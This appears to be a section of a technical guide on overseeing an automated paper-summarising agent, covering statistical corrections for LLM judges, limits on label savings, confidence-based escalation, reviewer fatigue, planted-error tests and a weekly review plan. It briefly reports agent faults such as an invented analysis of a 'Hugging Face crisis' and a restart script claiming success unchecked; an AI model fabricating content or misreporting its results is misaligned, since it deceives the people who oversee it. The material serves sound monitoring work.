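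Changing the agent's model can cause the same problem, because a judge may recognise one model's mistakes more easily than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this on test questions with known answers. On biology questions, the share of correct answers that one judge accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for Gemma 3. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

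The correction made the comparison worse because it divides any mismatch by the difference between recall and false-alarm rate. A difference of 0.5 doubles the mismatch, and a difference of 0.1 multiplies it by ten. Fiedler recommends reporting this difference for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting a corrected comparison. This check doesn't guarantee that the comparison is right. On maths questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's measured error rates looked similar, the shared correction still confidently favoured the wrong model.

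Fiedler compared models, not the same judge at different times, but the arithmetic applies to both. An owner who uses the correction should regularly label a few recent summaries and use them to recalculate the judge's error rates, especially after changing the agent or the judge.

### Limits on how bad the judge can be

When labels are scarce, an estimation method can produce implausible estimates of the judge's error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by limiting the values the method may consider.

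The method starts from maximum likelihood, which uses both the human labels and the judge's verdicts on unread output to find the combination of base rate, recall and false-alarm rate that would make the observed counts most probable. It adds the requirement that the judge's recall and false-alarm rate stay within 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels. Each interval has a 75% probability of containing the true value if the method's starting assumptions hold.

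For the 60 labels above, the limits are about 35% to 84% for recall and about 9% to 19% for the false-alarm rate. The most probable combination lies within these limits, so they don't change the estimated base rate of 4.6%. They would matter if the judge had flagged 25% of the unread summaries instead of 13%. Without limits, the method would account for much of the excess by raising the false-alarm rate to about 20%. The limits cap that rate at about 19%, so the method would attribute more of the excess to bad summaries.

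This helps if the agent has become worse but misleads if the judge has changed since the owner collected the labels, so the limits don't solve the problem of drift. A 75% interval should also miss the true value about a quarter of the time, and such misses bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in return for less random variation. They show that this trade helps mainly with small samples, because random variation shrinks as data accumulate while the bias from a wrong limit remains. They also find that when failures are rare, a wrong limit on the false-alarm rate harms the estimate far more than a wrong limit on recall, by a ratio of 19 to 1 at a 5% base rate.

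In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the limits reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) by up to about 9%, roughly as much as 10% more human labels would. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group had a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than the best competing method. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, which suits the owner of a small agent. But the method assumes that outputs are independent, so if summaries from the same night shared faults, its estimate would look more certain than it should.

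### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating the judge's recall and false-alarm rate. It takes the judge's average over the unread output and corrects it by the judge's average error on a random sample that a person has labelled:

$$\hat\theta = \text{flagged share of unread} - (\text{flagged share of read} - \text{bad share of read})$$

In the four-week example, the judge flagged 13% of the 500 unread summaries. Of the 60 summaries that the owner read, the judge flagged 15%, but 5% were bad. The judge's share was 10 percentage points too high on this sample, so the estimated share of bad summaries is $13\% - 10\% = 3\%$.

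Compared with the owner's own count of 5%, this is a large adjustment on the word of an unreliable judge. A weighted version, usually called PPI++, gives the judge only as much influence as it deserves:

$$\hat\theta = \text{bad share of read} + \lambda\,(\text{flagged share of unread} - \text{flagged share of read})$$

With a weight $\lambda$ of 1, this is the ordinary PPI estimate, and with 0 it is the human count alone. At these sample sizes, the best weight for the example judge is about 0.19, which gives $5\% + 0.19 \times (13\% - 15\%) = 4.6\%$. The estimate is slightly below the human count of 5% because the judge flagged 15% of the read summaries but 13% of the unread ones, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average.

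For any weight fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased, or right on average over many samples. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that this holds even if the judge is biased. If the judge becomes stricter, it flags more summaries in both groups, and the change cancels when one group's rate is subtracted from the other's. But the owner must choose the labelled summaries at random from the same period as the unread ones. With last month's labels, if the agent's base rate doubled to 10%, this judge's weighted estimate would rise only to about 5.5%, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula would give 10%. Old labels are therefore safer with Rogan–Gladen if only the agent has changed. Fresh labels with PPI work whether the change is in the agent or the judge.

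### How many human labels a judge saves

The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes $\rho^2$ as the share of the variation in the human verdicts that the judge explains. If the judge has graded far more output than the person has labelled, and the owner uses the best weight, $\rho^2$ is also the share of human labels that the judge saves. For yes-or-no verdicts,

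$$\rho^2 = \frac{(\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate})^2\;\theta(1-\theta)}{f(1-f)}$$

where $f$ is the flagged share. For the example judge, $f$ is 0.125, so

$$\rho^2 = \frac{0.50^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.125 \times 0.875} = \frac{0.0119}{0.1094} \approx 0.11$$

It saves about 11% of the labels. A much better judge, with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, flags 6.4% of the summaries:

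$$\rho^2 = \frac{0.88^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.064 \times 0.936} = \frac{0.0368}{0.0599} \approx 0.61$$

This judge saves about 61% of the labels. The next table shows how many labels each method needs to estimate the 5% rate to within 2 percentage points, using variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It assumes independent summaries and an unlimited number of judge verdicts.

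| Method | Judge with 60% recall, 10% false alarms | Judge with 90% recall, 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 460 | 460 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the same labels | 3,750 | 290 |
| PPI without weighting | 1,050 | 230 |
| PPI with the best weight | 410 | 180 |

With the weaker judge, both unweighted PPI and Rogan–Gladen give the owner a worse estimate than the human labels alone. Only weighted PPI is, in theory, never worse than the labels alone, because it can reduce the judge's weight to zero.

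In practice, the owner has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels, and a bad estimate can cancel a small gain. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that with $n$ labels, the judge helps only if its correlation with the human verdicts exceeds $(n/2-2)^{-1/2}$. The example judge has a correlation of 0.33, so it would start to help at about 23 labels. The rule was derived for data that follow a bell curve, which rare yes-or-no faults don't. With 30 labels, there is a 21% chance that the owner finds no bad summary at all and so learns nothing about the judge's recall.

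The agent also produces a limited number of summaries. If the owner reads 30 of the week's 140, the judge adds verdicts on only the other 110, and the savings fall to about 9% for the weaker judge and 48% for the better one.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, using a tenth of the votes as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals for one chatbot's share of wins were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with ordinary PPI and 27 to 30 with the weighted version. Intervals from the judge's raw verdicts were narrower but, for several combinations of judge and chatbots, never contained the true value. The weighted method was clearly the best of these, but a standard interval from the 41 to 49 labelled human votes alone would have been narrower still, at about 23 to 26 points, so the judges, one of which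 was GPT-5.2, seem to have added nothing useful in this test.

### The limit of twice the data

A better method of combining the labels and verdicts cannot make up for a weak judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that for yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method has a lower variance than PPI with the best weight. That method makes each human label at most as informative as $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels used without the judge.

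Their main theorem limits this factor for judges that are no more accurate than the model they grade. Let $b$ be the share of the agent's outputs that are good, and let $A$ be the share of outputs on which the judge agrees with the human verdict. Then

$$\text{if } 0.5 \le A \le b, \text{ then } \rho^2 \le 0.5$$

so the judge can at best double the value of the human labels, however many outputs it grades. The paper's subtitle puts it as "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data".

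For a judge whose recall exceeds its false-alarm rate, a short argument shows why.

1. If the judge is no more accurate than the agent, it makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad outputs.
2. The judge's mistakes are missed bad outputs and false alarms. The bad outputs are those it misses and those it catches. Taking the misses away from both totals leaves at least as many false alarms as correct flags, so the judge's precision is at most 50%.
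3. The squared correlation can also be written as

$$\rho^2 = (\text{precision} - \text{bad share of unflagged output}) \times (\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate})$$

The first factor is at most 0.5 and the second is at most 1, so $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5.

The example judge easily meets the theorem's condition, because it agrees with the human verdict 88.5% of the time (16.1 mistakes a week), while the agent succeeds 95% of the time (7 bad summaries a week). The better judge agrees 97.6% of the time, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and each human label is worth about 2.6 labels used without a judge.

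A judge can have a high agreement rate and still not come near the limit. Each of the four judges in the next table makes seven mistakes on the week's 140 summaries, so its agreement rate with the human verdicts is 95%.

| Bad summaries caught, of 7 | Good summaries flagged | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 47% |
| 4 | 4 | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | 6% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

A reliable agent is therefore hard to evaluate with few human labels, because its judge has to be even more reliable. In a more general version of the theorem, a judge that makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the agent can make each human label worth at most $2/\varepsilon$ labels. Replacing nine in ten human labels would require an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 or less, which for the paper agent means no more than 1.4 wrong verdicts in a week of 140 summaries.

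Dorner and colleagues measured the factor on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. With yes-or-no verdicts, it stayed below two, and was often much lower, except when leading models judged a far weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead raised the factor somewhat. It then slightly exceeded two for one model that was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for models close to the judge's level or above it. The models date from 2024, so a current judge might do better on the same tests, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models people use.

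### Ways around the limit

The theorem's limit of two applies only when the judge is right no more often than the agent. Grading can be easier than the agent's task, since finding the sentence that contradicts a claim may take less skill than summarising the whole paper. A judge with the paper and a narrow question might therefore be right more often than the agent, and the limit would not apply. The theorem also covers only unbiased methods, so the method of Shen and colleagues can in principle do better by accepting some bias, although the gains they measured are modest.

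The owner can also stop choosing summaries with equal probability. Dorner and colleagues mention stratified sampling, which divides the output into groups and samples each separately. The judge's flags provide two natural groups. For the example judge, 24% of flagged summaries are bad, compared with 2.3% of unflagged ones. The flagged group is more uncertain, so each label there is more informative. The best plan is to take about 29% of the labels from the flagged summaries, although they make up only 12.5% of the output. The owner then weights the two results by the size of each group:

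$$\hat\theta = 0.125 \times \text{bad share of flagged sample} + 0.875 \times \text{bad share of unflagged sample}$$

With 60 labels, that means reading about 17 flagged and 43 unflagged summaries. If the groups' fault rates are roughly as expected, this takes about 29% fewer labels than human reading alone, instead of 11% fewer. With the better judge, the saving rises from 61% to about 80%. The owner can't skip the unflagged group, because it contains on average 2.8 of the week's seven bad summaries, which labels from the flagged group can't reveal.

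## Keeping a person in the review

The human labels in these estimates come from a person who reads the summaries alongside the papers. That person can also stop a bad summary before anyone relies on it, and their corrections can improve the agent's prompt. The owner has about an hour a week for this, so has to decide which summaries to read and when.

### Five ways to use a reader's time

Suppose checking one summary takes three minutes with the paper open at the right passages. Checking all 140 would take seven hours a week, which defeats the purpose of the agent. The table compares five options. Its flags come from the judge in the last section, which has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

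| Option | What it can prevent | Time per week | When it finds a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before delivery | Harm from any bad summary that the reviewer recognises | 7 hours for everything, 3 minutes for each selected summary | Before delivery |
| Random sample | Lasting faults that no check looks for | 30 minutes for 10 summaries | Within days if the fault is common, after months if it is rare |
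| Reading what the judge flags | Reliance on bad summaries that the judge recognises | About 53 minutes for 17.5 flags | The next morning, if somebody reads the flags daily |
| Session as an ordinary user | More digests that are late, shallow or hard to read | 30 minutes | Within a week |
| Corrections from recipients | Repeats of faults that a recipient notices | A few minutes | After delivery, or never |

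Full approval before delivery is the only option that can stop every kind of visible fault in time. Someone has to read every output, and the wait for approval also delays delivery, since a digest ready at 02:40 is held until somebody wakes up. Many agents' work can wait. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or on trial, and 15 of the agents could work without anyone waiting for the answer. Approval makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email to customers. Most of the paper agent's summaries only inform its reader, but one on a medical treatment might lead to a decision, so the owner could hold back only summaries of treatments for approval.

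Reading the flags finds the most faults per hour. Of 20 flagged summaries, about 4.8 are bad, against one in 20 random ones.

Corrections from recipients take almost no effort to collect, but recipients can correct only what they notice. The paper agent's reader will spot a summary of a protein folding paper, but the reversed conclusion about methods A and B looks like any other sentence. Feedback can also arrive very late. One of Pan's teams runs an agent for insurance approvals and learns of mistakes only from their consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients. According to *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), practitioners would like automated evaluation but still depend on their own intuition, user feedback and expert opinion. A "this is wrong" link beside each summary would make corrections easier to send, but a week without corrections would still be weak evidence that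 the summaries were right.

### Wu's weekly session

Wu set a fixed weekly time for reading as a user. The operator spends 30 minutes looking at what the assistant delivered and may not write any code during that time. Wu doesn't explain the ban, but it presumably stops the operator from spending the half hour fixing the first fault they see.

The session covers four topics, which Wu lists without further instructions. For the paper agent, they could become these questions:

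| Wu's topic | Question for the paper agent's reader |
|---|---|
| Alert noise | Which of this week's alerts needed action, and which did I ignore? |
| Push latency | Did each digest arrive in time to be useful? |
| Information density | How much of the digest was worth reading? |
| Response quality | Did the summaries answer what I wanted to know about the papers? |

Most automatic checks can't answer these questions because the answers depend on the reader. For example, they can miss that the chat app folds a 4,000-character message, or that a digest's findings are accurate but trivial. Wu found one fault after a user who had expected a different number of messages asked, "why two windows?"

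Wu reports that the session kept finding more silent failures than the automatic checks did, but doesn't say how many the session found. The session can also miss faulty output that looks convincing. The weekly review that a backup script had filled with leftover headings looked plausible for weeks, and the invented Hugging Face crisis read like a normal analysis. A person who reads only the digest has much the same limits as a judge that hasn't seen the paper. The session is therefore suited to finding problems with delivery and usefulness, and the owner still needs to compare some summaries with their papers.

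### Why flags need a random sample beside them

An owner who reads only the flagged summaries learns how often the judge raises a false alarm, but learns nothing about the bad summaries it passes. The example judge passes an average of 2.8 bad summaries a week.

That number can grow without warning. Suppose the agent starts to misread tables in a way the judge doesn't detect, and this adds seven bad summaries a week. The judge still flags 4.2 bad summaries, and it has seven fewer good ones to flag by mistake. The owner therefore sees total flags fall slightly, from 17.5 to 16.8, even though the share of bad summaries has doubled.

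Reading ten random unflagged summaries each week would give the owner a chance to notice. Before the change, about 2.3% of unflagged summaries are bad, and the owner would find at least one bad summary in 21% of weeks. Afterwards, 8% are bad, and the owner would find at least one in 56% of weeks. The first bad summary they find would also show them what kind of mistake the judge misses, so they could add it to the judge's instructions.

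A program should draw the sample after the agent has finished. If the reader picks the summaries, they will tend to choose the interesting papers, or short ones when they have little time.

### Escalation when the judge is unsure

Many judges can output a confidence level with each verdict, so the owner could read only the low-confidence cases. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) develops a version of this idea with a statistical guarantee. Its judges compare two answers and predict which one people prefer.

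1. The method prompts a judge several times, typically five, each time with a few examples of one person's earlier choices. It averages the resulting probabilities, and the average for the winning answer is the judge's confidence. Confidence is low when the simulated people disagree.
2. The researchers compare the judge's choices with about 500 human labels. They start with a very high confidence threshold and lower it for as long as they can be 90% sure that the judge agrees with people often enough above it.
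3. A cheap model judges each pair first. If its confidence is below the threshold, a stronger model takes over. If the strongest model is also unsure, the method gives no verdict.

With a target of 90% agreement on pairs of summaries, the method judged 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 repetitions. GPT-4 Turbo, which judged every pair, never met the target.

This result is of limited use for a digest, partly because the method declined to judge 44.3% of the pairs. At that rate, the paper agent's owner would have to read 62 summaries a week, which would take about three hours. On chatbot answers, people also disagreed more among themselves about the pairs the method declined, so low confidence partly reflects differences in taste, not necessarily mistakes by the agent.

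The other limitation is the target itself. Because 95% of the summaries are good, a judge that confidently passes every summary would meet a 90% target without escalating anything. An owner looking for rare faults should instead set a limit on the share of bad summaries among those the judge passes. Checking that limit takes many labels. To be 90% sure that the share is at most 2%, the owner would have to read 114 passed summaries without finding a fault.

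### Later tests of judge confidence

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, tested Jung's method on four datasets with two other sets of judges. They set a target of 85% agreement, which the method should meet in at least 90% of runs. It met the target in 37% to 91% of runs, depending on the data and the judges. The two results for summaries were 59% and 74%. Their own method, which trains a small network to estimate confidence from about 3,000 extra examples per dataset, did better in all eight comparisons but reached 90% in only two.

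Jin and colleagues blame the assumption that agreement rises with confidence, which sometimes fails in their data. This is probably only part of the explanation. With a single judge, lowering the threshold step by step protects the target even when agreement rises unevenly, though it produces fewer verdicts. Something else in the set-up, such as the size of the test sets or the way the judges were combined, may have contributed. Whatever the cause, a guarantee from a paper needs a fresh test on the owner's own data.

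*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used newer models. JEV is a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict and its probability, with no explanation. When JEV's confidence fell below a preset threshold, the researchers sent the case to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive judge in their test. They did this for 31% of 1,610 pairs of answers. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much.

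Confidence worked much less well on prose. Three judges with no reference text checked 200 general chatbot answers, half of them faulty, for invented content. They matched the human labels on 54% to 56% of the answers, barely better than guessing, but their average confidence was between 91% and 96%. JEV was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. An owner who sends only low-confidence verdicts to a person would miss most of the errors of a judge like this. On a separate set of 400 summaries, where the judges had the source document, they matched about 70% of the labels.

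Li and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with about 100 labels from the owner's work. Their tests mostly compared two answers, and errors were fairly common in those comparisons. But 100 random summaries from the paper agent contain about five bad ones, too few to estimate how often the judge confidently passes a bad summary.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge with low confidence first searches the web for evidence. If its confidence stays low, it abstains and flags the case for human review, but the experiment did not include that review. Jung, Jin and Li all passed doubtful cases to stronger models. None of the four studies measured how well people handle these cases, which may be harder than average for them too.

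### How teams review agents now

Besides their interviews, Pan and colleagues ran a survey between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 responses about agents in use or on trial. Only 31 respondents answered the question on evaluation, which let them choose several methods: 74% used human review, 52% an LLM judge and 42% fixed rules. The paper's abstract says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the question can't show which method respondents relied on most. With 31 replies, sampling error alone gives the 74% figure a range of roughly 57% to 86%. The sample may also be skewed because many respondents came through the researchers' own networks.

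In the interviews, every team that used an LLM judge also used human review. Some had the judge rate its confidence in each answer, then sent experts the doubtful answers and a random sample of the confident ones. The example judge needs the same combination.

In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The paper agent makes about 22 tool calls with nobody watching, so people have fewer chances to catch a mistake during its run than with most of the surveyed agents.

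Software teams have the best data on what happens when output grows faster than the time to review it. Their work is divided into pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they are merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests from a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

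By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company handled the extra volume partly with more human reviews but mostly with automatic ones.

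Other, less detailed studies support the same conclusion. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public AI projects of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for those that did was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor instead of by pull request, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active people.

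Adding an AI reviewer may not relieve human reviewers. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up, though they said it helped with quality and speed. Teams under the most pressure may be more likely to adopt AI review, which would hide a benefit.

### Anthropic's scheduled maintenance

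*An Alarm Clock and an Acceptance Check Can Maintain a Codebase* describes a post by Boris Cherny of Anthropic, whose team has Claude do routine maintenance on the company's apps every day. Over several weeks, these scheduled runs submitted 388 pull requests. By the time of the post, 180 had passed both automatic and human review and been merged.

The 46% that got through is not a success rate because, according to the article, nobody has said what happened to the other 208, which may have been wrong, duplicated, out of date or still waiting. The case shows that an approval step can run at this scale, but not how many faults the reviewers caught or missed.

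Two features of the set-up would suit other agents. When a run produces poor work, the team has Claude change the routine's instructions as well, so that the correction affects all later runs. The agent also gathers evidence before it asks for approval. If it suspects that a piece of code is no longer in use but can't prove it, it adds a line that records any use, checks the record the next day, and proposes deletion only if nothing used the code. The reviewer can then check the record, which is easier than judging the agent's opinion.

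### Mistakes by the reviewer

The calculations so far treat the person's verdict as correct. But reviewers miss faults too, and the conditions of this job make that more likely.

People tend to trust an automatic aid more than it deserves, which psychologists call automation bias. They miss problems the aid doesn't flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that the bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions don't prevent it. If the review page shows "Judge: pass" beside a summary, the reader may look at it less carefully. The reader would then repeat the judge's mistakes in the random sample, which the owner relies on to find them.

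Rare faults are also easier to miss than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task that resembles baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that this was mainly because people became more willing to answer that there was no tool after seeing many pictures without one.

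Checking a summary against a paper takes minutes, while checking a picture takes seconds, so the percentages don't apply to summaries, but the tendency probably does. After forty good summaries, a reader expects the next one to be good. If the paper agent's reader missed 30% of bad summaries, a true rate of 5% bad summaries would be recorded as 3.5%.

A reviewer under pressure may also approve out of habit. He et al. counted reviews with a written comment separately from silent approvals. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while their silent approvals roughly doubled, so nearly all of the extra reviews were the kind that takes the least effort. The share of pull requests with a commented review fell from about 39% to 21%. Some silent approvals surely followed careful reading, since good code needs no comment.

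The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed about the same, which He and colleagues see as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They acknowledge that this measure is rough. Somebody has to notice a fault before they can reverse the change, so less careful review could also delay the discovery of faults.

### Planted errors and other remedies

Airports test baggage screeners during normal work. Software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and then shows whether the screener spotted them. An owner can test the person who reads the summaries in the same way. A program copies two summaries from the week, reverses a conclusion in one and changes the number of participants in the other, and mixes them with the summaries awaiting review. The altered copies must never reach the digest. After the session, the program shows the reader what it changed.

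The planted errors let the owner estimate the reader's recall. If the reader finds 14 of 20 planted errors over ten weeks, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. The owner can then divide the share of summaries that the reader marked as bad by 70% to get a better estimate of the true share. This estimate will still be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, as crude reversals of a claim often are.

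Planted errors may also keep the reader alert by making faults less rare. The evidence for this comes from laboratory experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007, in which short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. Two planted errors a week give the reader much less practice than those experiments did.

A second reader can reveal what the first one misses, provided that they can't see each other's verdicts. If they find $a$ and $b$ bad summaries in the same sample, and $m$ of these are the same, the total number of bad summaries is about

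$$\frac{a \times b}{m}$$

For example, if one reader finds 12 faults, the other finds 10 and 8 of these are the same, the estimated total is 15. Together they found 14, so both probably missed about one. The formula assumes that the readers miss faults independently, so the estimate will be too low if some misreadings are so subtle that both readers tend to miss them. Because a second reader doubles the work, the owner might have only a small part of the sample read twice. An owner who works alone can regrade a few old summaries after a month, without looking at the earlier verdicts.

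Showing the source beside each claim saves the reader from searching a twenty-page paper. The best evidence that this helps comes from LLM judges, which Kumar and colleagues found far more accurate with the source than without it. For people, the choice of passage matters. The summary that reversed the comparison of methods A and B came with an exact quotation, and a reader who saw only "Method A reached 12% and method B 9%" might well have approved it. A separate program should select the passage and include the caption that labels the figures as error rates. The reader should give a verdict before seeing the LLM judge's.

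Short rotations are the usual answer to tiredness. European aviation rules normally let a screener study X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least ten minutes away from them. That limit is for a different job, so 20 minutes may not be right for reading summaries. But splitting the work over two days takes no extra time and lets the reader find some faults earlier.

### A plan for one hour a week

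The following plan for the paper agent assumes that reviewing a summary takes three minutes and that three summaries a week could lead to a serious decision. A rule in ordinary code picks out those summaries, for example by medical subject or by topics the reader has marked.

| Task | Summaries | Minutes | Expected bad summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve high-stakes summaries before delivery | 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
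| Read one random summary from each night | 7 | 21 | 0.35 |
| Read the judge's most serious flags | 5 | 15 | 1.2 |
| Look for planted errors | 2 | 6 | 2 planted |
| Record the verdicts and read one digest as a user | | 9 | |
| Total | 17 | 60 | 1.7 real, 2 planted |

The scheduler sends the rest of the digest at the usual time and holds back only the high-stakes summaries until the reader approves them in the morning. The other 14 go into one pile in random order, without the judge's verdicts, and the reader reviews half on Wednesday and half on Sunday. About a quarter of the pile is faulty, counting the planted errors, so the reader has a reason to pay attention.

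Taking one summary from each night prevents the whole sample from coming from a single night with a broken tool. Only these seven count towards the estimated share of bad summaries, because including the ones the judge flagged for looking bad would push the estimate up.

The figure of 1.2 bad summaries among the flags assumes that the most serious flags are no more reliable than the rest. If the judge ranks the flags well, the reader will find more bad summaries than that.

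The owner also needs a rule for pausing the agent, written in advance, because it is otherwise tempting to explain away each bad week. A reasonable rule is to stop delivery if the reader finds one fault that could cause serious harm, or two bad summaries among the week's seven randomly chosen ones. The next table shows how the second condition would work for a reader who recognises every bad summary and for one who recognises 70%.

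| True share of bad summaries | Average time to a pause, perfect reader | Average time to a pause, reader who finds 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (normal) | 23 weeks | 44 weeks |
| 10% | 7 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 30% | 1.5 weeks | 2.2 weeks |

In the first row every pause is a false alarm, so the owner would stop a healthy agent about once or twice a year. If the reader misses both planted errors in a week, that week shouldn't count as clean, and the reader should reread the seven random summaries on another day. A reader who finds 70% of planted errors will miss both in about one week out of eleven.

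While delivery is paused, the agent can keep writing digests to a folder so the owner can use them to look for the fault. Delivery should resume only after somebody has found the fault or read a fresh sample from several nights.

The message about the pause has to reach the owner by a route that doesn't depend on the agent. In one of Wu's incidents, the program that connects the assistant to the chat apps was down for nine hours, and three alarms failed. A filter for quiet hours blocked both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A second program wrote a warning to its log but sent no alert. A restart script reported success without checking whether the restart had worked.

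### What the plan would miss

Most bad summaries would still reach the reader uncorrected. Of the seven in an average week, the reviewer would open about 1.7 and, at a catch rate of 70%, recognise 1.2. If they spent the time on 17 flagged summaries instead, they would open about four bad ones and recognise almost three, but they couldn't tell when the judge started missing more. An owner who has just changed the agent or the judge should favour the random sample. After several stable months, it makes sense to move some of the time to the flagged summaries.

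A modest decline would continue for a long time before the agent was paused. If the share of bad summaries doubled to 10%, the reader who finds 70% of them would take 12 weeks on average to trigger a pause, and the agent would have delivered about 85 extra bad summaries by then. Canary tasks might reveal the change sooner if it also affected summaries of the stored papers.

The plan also depends on the rule that picks out high-stakes summaries. The rule could treat a psychology paper with a finding about medication as ordinary reading. And because the reader starts from the summaries, they can't see the papers the agent never chose. To find those, they would have to search the archive themselves now and then and compare the results with that night's digest.
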